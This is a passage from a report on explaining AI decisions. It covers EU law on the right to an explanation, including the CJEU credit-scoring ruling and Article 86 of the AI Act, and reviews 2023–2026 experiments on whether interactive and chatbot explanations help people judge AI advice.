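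The judges also wrote that the national court "could" find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, but as an option for the national court, not a general requirement. A company could comply with a tool that lets people change their data and see how the result changes, but the judgment doesn't require one, and a sentence or two could be enough.

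The Robex findings apply to this ruling only in part. Robex's clients were deciding whether to follow advice, while the woman in Austria had already been refused and wanted to contest the decision. She might gain a lot from learning that the company had used a wrong address, even if she never understood the scoring system. The experiment also tested feature-based explanations, not the counterfactual kind that the judges mention. Still, it undermines the assumption that information is useful to people just because it is short and clearly written. The ruling requires information to be intelligible, but someone still has to check whether readers understand it.

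### Article 86 of the AI Act

Maxwell and Dumas criticised the Commission's draft of the EU AI Act for containing no explicit duty to explain individual results. The final Act partly fills this gap. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, people can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on them, and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that used the system, not its developer, must give the explanation.

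The Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes assessing whether people are creditworthy, so article 86 could help someone refused a loan. It would probably not help a client of Robex, because investment advice isn't on the list and the client makes the decision herself.

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a set of amendments, then moved the obligations for Annex III systems to December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, gives the date as 2 December and specifies that the delay concerns Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it has applied since August 2026.

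But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the developer's duty to supply the information a bank would need for its explanation. An applicant who relies on article 86 before December 2027 can expect the bank to dispute whether its model counts as high-risk yet.

### An explanation for the supervisor

One could accept everything in the Robex study and still defend the French rule. In the final version of her slide on the aims of article L.522-5, Bertrand put question marks after understanding and calibrated trust, but not after the sellers' responsibility. She noted that explanations leave a written record, which allows direct and indirect supervision of intermediaries.

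A supervisor could ask a robo-adviser for a thousand recommendations with their reasons and compare them with the clients' answers. If the company told cautious 70-year-olds that their "long investment horizon" justified buying shares, the supervisor would have evidence against it, even if no client had read the explanation. A company that must give reasons also has a motive to avoid a model whose recommendations it can't justify. And a client who ignored the explanation when she bought the contract may show it to a lawyer five years later.

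Vilone, Sovrano and Lognoul (2024), in *On the Explainability of Financial Robo-Advice Systems*, describe a similar duty for investment advice under MiFID II, the EU directive on financial markets. Firms must explain how a recommendation suits a non-professional client's goals, knowledge, attitude to risk and capacity to bear losses. They remain fully responsible for assessing suitability even when they automate the advice. The EU's securities regulator also tells them in its guidelines to offer interactive text or something similar to clients who want more detail.

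This defence is plausible, but neither experiment measured whether supervisors catch more bad advice when they have the explanations. The defence also weakens the case for showing every client the same explanation. A supervisor needs a complete and exact record, which is close to the opposite of a short, friendly text, and the friendly version sometimes led Robex's users to trust too much.

The law can keep the two separate. In the Austrian case, the CJEU ruled that a company claiming trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Télécom Paris reports that Maxwell made a related distinction at the March 2023 seminar, between three purposes of human control of algorithms: detecting errors, ensuring a fair process and establishing accountability. He recommended testing how people and machines perform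 together for each purpose separately. For article L.522-5, that would mean one test with clients and another with the inspectors who read the files.

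## Whether interaction helps people judge AI advice, experiments from 2023 to 2026

Maxwell listed three purposes for human control, and researchers have since paid most attention to one of them, detecting errors. In a typical experiment, participants see an AI's answer with some kind of explanation, and the researchers count how often the participants' final answers are correct.

### Choosing what to see and changing the input

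Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, showed 24 people explanations of a model that identifies birds in photographs. The explanations used heatmaps, bar charts of named body parts, or matching patches from other photographs. Each came in a static version and three interactive ones:

- **Filters:** a slider hid the less important parts of the explanation.
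- **Overlays:** hovering over the explanation brought up the name or location of a body part.
- **Image editing:** six menus let participants change the bird, for example from red wings to blue, and see the new prediction and explanation.

In the 2023 review's terms, filters and overlays are selective and image editing is mutable. Participants significantly preferred overlays to static explanations, and twelve said that filters made the explanations less overwhelming.

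Image editing overwhelmed 12 of the 24 participants. Six menus with two settings each allowed 64 possible birds, and a single edit could change both the prediction and the explanation. In 61 of 72 trials, they coped by making one change and undoing it before trying the next. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that designers enforce this by allowing only one edit at a time.

But editing also helped some participants correct their reading of the bar chart, which the other tools did not do. Sixteen participants found the static chart confusing, partly because it crossed out body parts missing from the photograph. Six of them worked out what it meant by editing the bird and watching the chart change.

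This is weak evidence on whether interaction helps people judge predictions. Participants had about two minutes with each mock-up and were asked to name the most and least important body parts. Panigrahi and colleagues also warn that the static and interactive versions are not directly comparable. For example, the filtered heatmap had no colour gradient, so people may have liked it more for its simpler picture than for its slider.

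An earlier bird experiment did measure how well people judge AI advice. Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024), in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always …*, had 18 machine-learning experts make 1,400 decisions to accept or reject a model's identification. In the interactive version, the experts could also choose which patches of the photograph the model should use and see the resulting prediction. They were right 72.68% of the time with static explanations and 73.57% with interactive ones. When the model was wrong, they caught the mistake about 60% of the time with either type.

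The outcome of the interaction seems to have mattered more. When the model changed from a wrong answer to the right one, the experts correctly rejected its original answer 65.43% of the time. When it repeated its wrong answer, they did so only 52.55% of the time, barely above chance. A user who tests a model and gets the same answer again may reasonably take that as confirmation, so experimenting could entrench a mistake. The photographs on which the model repeated its wrong answer may also have been harder for people.

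In *Selective Explanations*, the system selects which features to emphasise when it explains a new case. People first mark what they consider relevant in a small sample of cases, and a second model learns from these marks what a reader is likely to find relevant. The system then emphasises those features.

The 118 participants in the first of two experiments supplied this input themselves. In the second, which had 161 participants, a panel of similar people supplied it. The researchers concluded that selective explanations can reduce overreliance, although the first experiment was inconclusive on this. Participants in the second experiment gave no input, so any benefit from the panel's input came from better-chosen content. A designer could put the same content in a static explanation.

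### Asking questions

*May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (Zhang, Yang and Li, 2023) gives some idea of what a very good conversation can achieve. The study asked 120 people to pick the most accurate of three image classifiers. All three gave the same answers on the pictures shown, so participants had to base their choice on the explanations. Half then chatted with a human expert they believed was an AI system, while the other half spent 15 minutes reading about the explanations.

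With explanations from LIME, the tool that approximates a model around a single case, accuracy rose from 38% to 53% after the chat but only from 37% to 40% after reading. Participants who chatted also trusted the explanations more. But many of their questions were about machine learning in general, so the expert gave them information that the readers lacked. A better set of written answers might have helped the readers just as much.

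Real chatbots have done less well. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. They looked at 11 facts about each of ten applicants and decided alone. They then saw the AI's advice, which was right 70% of the time, and could change their decisions.

One group saw only the advice. Another had a dashboard with five kinds of explanation, including feature-based explanations, counterfactual explanations and a tool for changing the applicant's details. Three groups got the same five kinds through a chat. One chat followed a script, another followed a script that also referred to the participant's own reasons, and the third used GPT-4, a large language model (LLM), to answer free-form questions.

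| Group | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Final accuracy | Average time in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 min |
| Scripted chat | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 min |
| Scripted chat using their reasons | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 min |
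| LLM chat | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 min |

The explanations made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right. All four groups with explanations gave up correct answers significantly more often than the advice-only group, and the LLM chat group did so significantly more often than the dashboard group. Only the scripted chat significantly improved people's acceptance of correct advice. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between groups (p = 0.059), and no group matched the 70% that people would have scored by accepting all the advice. In the Robex experiment, a conversational style also sometimes raised clients' trust to their detriment.

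He and colleagues write in their abstract that conversation can improve understanding and trust compared with a dashboard, but in their tests neither differed significantly between the scripted chats and the dashboard. The LLM chat group scored worse than the others on an objective measure of understanding, but that measure is questionable. It compares the three facts that participants said had most influenced their own decision with the facts that mattered most to the model, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score.

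He and colleagues suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people who have seen an explanation think they understand the system better than they do. This would fit the results, but they did not test it directly. The experiment also had no static explanation, so we can't tell whether the dashboard was more misleading than a printed page with the same charts. The comparison between the chats and the dashboard is easier to interpret because all used the same explanation methods, although the LLM added its own commentary. He and colleagues added the LLM group as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan.

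Participants with the LLM chat took 40 minutes longer over the whole study than those with only the advice, or about four minutes longer per application. At that rate, an officer with 40 applications a day would need another two hours and 40 minutes. An experienced officer would be faster, and the researchers required chat users to view at least two explanations per case, but the officer would still need some reason to think the extra time improved her decisions.

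Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, tested whether a chatbot is better than prewritten answers. In May 2026 they reported preliminary results from 42 people who forecast bike rentals with help from a model. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made some implausible predictions, such as higher demand in strong winds. Everyone saw charts of how each factor affected the model's forecast. One group could ask an LLM chatbot about the charts, and the other had a fixed list of questions and answers. After 16 practice cases with feedback, participants forecast new cases without the chatbot or the list.

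The model's forecasts were off by 121 rentals on average, and the participants' by 99. In the crime tasks from 2021, people with AI help had never significantly outperformed the AI. The model's bike forecasts may have been easier to improve on because everybody knows something about cycling in the wind, and the model had got the wind's effect wrong. But the experiment had no group that worked without the charts, so we can't tell whether the explanations contributed to the improvement or whether it came only from common sense and practice.

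The chatbot gave no measurable advantage. Its users were off by 101 rentals, and users of the fixed list by 98. Chatbot users answered 50% of the questions about the model correctly, compared with 47% for list users, and 34% compared with 31% of those about where it went wrong. Kruschel and colleagues doubt that a much larger sample would change the result. That seems too confident, because a rough calculation from their figures puts the chatbot's effect anywhere from reducing the error by 10 rentals to increasing it by 15, while the participants' whole advantage over the model was about 21. Participants also made only modest use of the help, which limited what the chatbot could do for them.

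### Correcting a misread explanation

Chatbots may be more useful for correcting misunderstandings of the explanation itself. For *Explanation Navigator* (September 2026), Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi first interviewed nine people about explanations of credit decisions. The participants read the charts fairly well but also drew conclusions that the charts could not support. One reasoned that if a factor had counted against an applicant, its value must be too low and should go up. That would be bad advice if the factor were the number of recent credit inquiries. The 32-year-old loan applicant's savings plan rested on a similar mistake.

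Xuan and colleagues then gave the nine people a dashboard with several explanations, followed by an ordinary chatbot that matched each question to a suitable explanation. They now had access to the right information, but many of their misreadings persisted. Some thought a second chart confirmed what they had wrongly inferred from the first.

The researchers' own chatbot, Explanation Navigator, checks whether the explanation on screen can answer the user's question. If not, the chatbot says why and shows one that can. In an online experiment with 316 people, one group got a single explanation with a brief note, another got a chatbot that only pointed out the explanation's limits, and a third got the full Navigator. Participants practised on two applicants, then answered questions about two new ones without the chatbot. For six of the ten questions, the correct answer was "cannot tell from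 this explanation".

| Correct "cannot tell" answers | Explanation alone | Chatbot that points out limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based explanation | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Chart of how changing one factor would affect the score | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

These are large improvements. Navigator users also did better on the questions that the explanation could answer, so they had not merely learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything.

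The experiment doesn't show that the conversation itself helped, however, because the group with only the explanation also lacked the chatbot's warnings and the second explanation. A printed list of common misreadings might have worked just as well, or it might have failed because people skip warnings that don't answer a question they have asked. Xuan and colleagues did not test this. They also did not ask participants to decide whether the AI's credit scores were right, so a loan officer who learned to read the charts correctly might still accept bad advice.

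*Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla, October 2026) kept the content more constant by using the same explanation methods in a chatbot and a dashboard. People with healthcare backgrounds used both tools to examine a model that predicts heart disease. When asked which factor had contributed most to one patient's prediction, four out of five answered correctly with the chatbot. With the dashboard, all five instead named the factor that mattered most across patients in general. Participants typically rated the chatbot two points higher on a five-point scale for ease of use and clarity, but trusted the two tools equally.

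The study is too small to support firm conclusions. Barbu and colleagues excluded five of the ten participants because their answers showed signs of AI assistance or other misconduct. One of the remaining five named the language model behind the chatbot when asked about the model that made the predictions. This is a worrying mistake for a clinician to make, because a chatbot's fluency is not evidence that the diagnosis is sound. All three participants whom the researchers interviewed wanted a combination of the two tools.

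### Checking a language model's reasoning

The best results for error detection come from a different kind of task, checking an LLM's step-by-step solutions to school maths problems. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) asked 125 undergraduates to review ten solutions each, nine of which contained an error. The plain version showed the reasoning as ordinary text. The interactive versions showed it as text in separate steps, as simple computer code, or as a diagram, with buttons for moving through it.

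| Format | Correctly judged the solution | Found the wrong step | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Interactive diagram | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain text on both measures of accuracy. The pairwise differences in time were not significant.

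Checking a maths solution differs from judging a prediction because the reader has all the facts she needs. One of the problems is to find the area, in square feet, of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. If a solution leaves out the conversion from inches to feet, the reader can see the mistake and correct it. She can judge whether the written steps are valid even if they don't describe what the LLM really computed. A loan officer, by contrast, can check every line of an explanation and still not know whether the applicant will repay.

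Even here, it's hard to say how much of the difference was due to interaction. The interactive versions also had a summary of the problem, colours that linked each quantity across the page, and a two-panel layout. A static page with the same colours and diagram might have worked just as well. Also, 90% of the solutions were wrong, so a student who called every solution wrong would have been right more often than any of the groups. The figures for finding the wrong step are therefore more convincing than those for accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also report the same test statistic for accuracy, for finding the wrong step and for time, which looks like a copying error in at least two places.

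### What has become of the review's findings

Later experiments mostly support the 2023 review's finding that users consider interactive explanations more useful. Students in the maths experiment preferred the interactive formats, and participants in the bird experiment liked overlays. But He and colleagues found no significant difference in rated usefulness between the dashboard and the chats, so adding conversation to a tool that is already interactive may not make it seem more useful.

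Interaction still usually takes longer. In the Navigator experiment, participants took about 16 minutes with the full chatbot and 10 with the explanation alone. The maths experiment is an exception, perhaps because a reader looking for an error has to go through every step in any format.

The finding that interaction improves human+AI performance now looks too broad. The experiments on bird decisions, loan decisions and bike forecasts don't support it, although the bird and bike experiments may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. Performance improved when people checked visible reasoning or learned what they could infer from an explanation, but in both cases the researchers had changed the content as well as the interaction.

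The review found conflicting results on overconfidence. The loan experiment suggests that chatbots in particular may contribute to it, but it isn't quite a direct test. He and colleagues asked participants how confident they were, but their main tests concern reliance, and people may follow advice without feeling sure of it. A direct test would compare each person's stated confidence with how often that person was right.

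The evidence on cognitive load is limited and mixed. Filters reduced the sense of overload in the bird study, while image editing increased it. Kruschel and colleagues measured load but have not yet published the results.

Researchers have made some progress on learning, which the review called underexplored. The bike and Navigator experiments both removed the help before the final test, and Navigator users retained what they had learned, at least for a few minutes. None of these experiments tracked how people's use of a tool changed over weeks.
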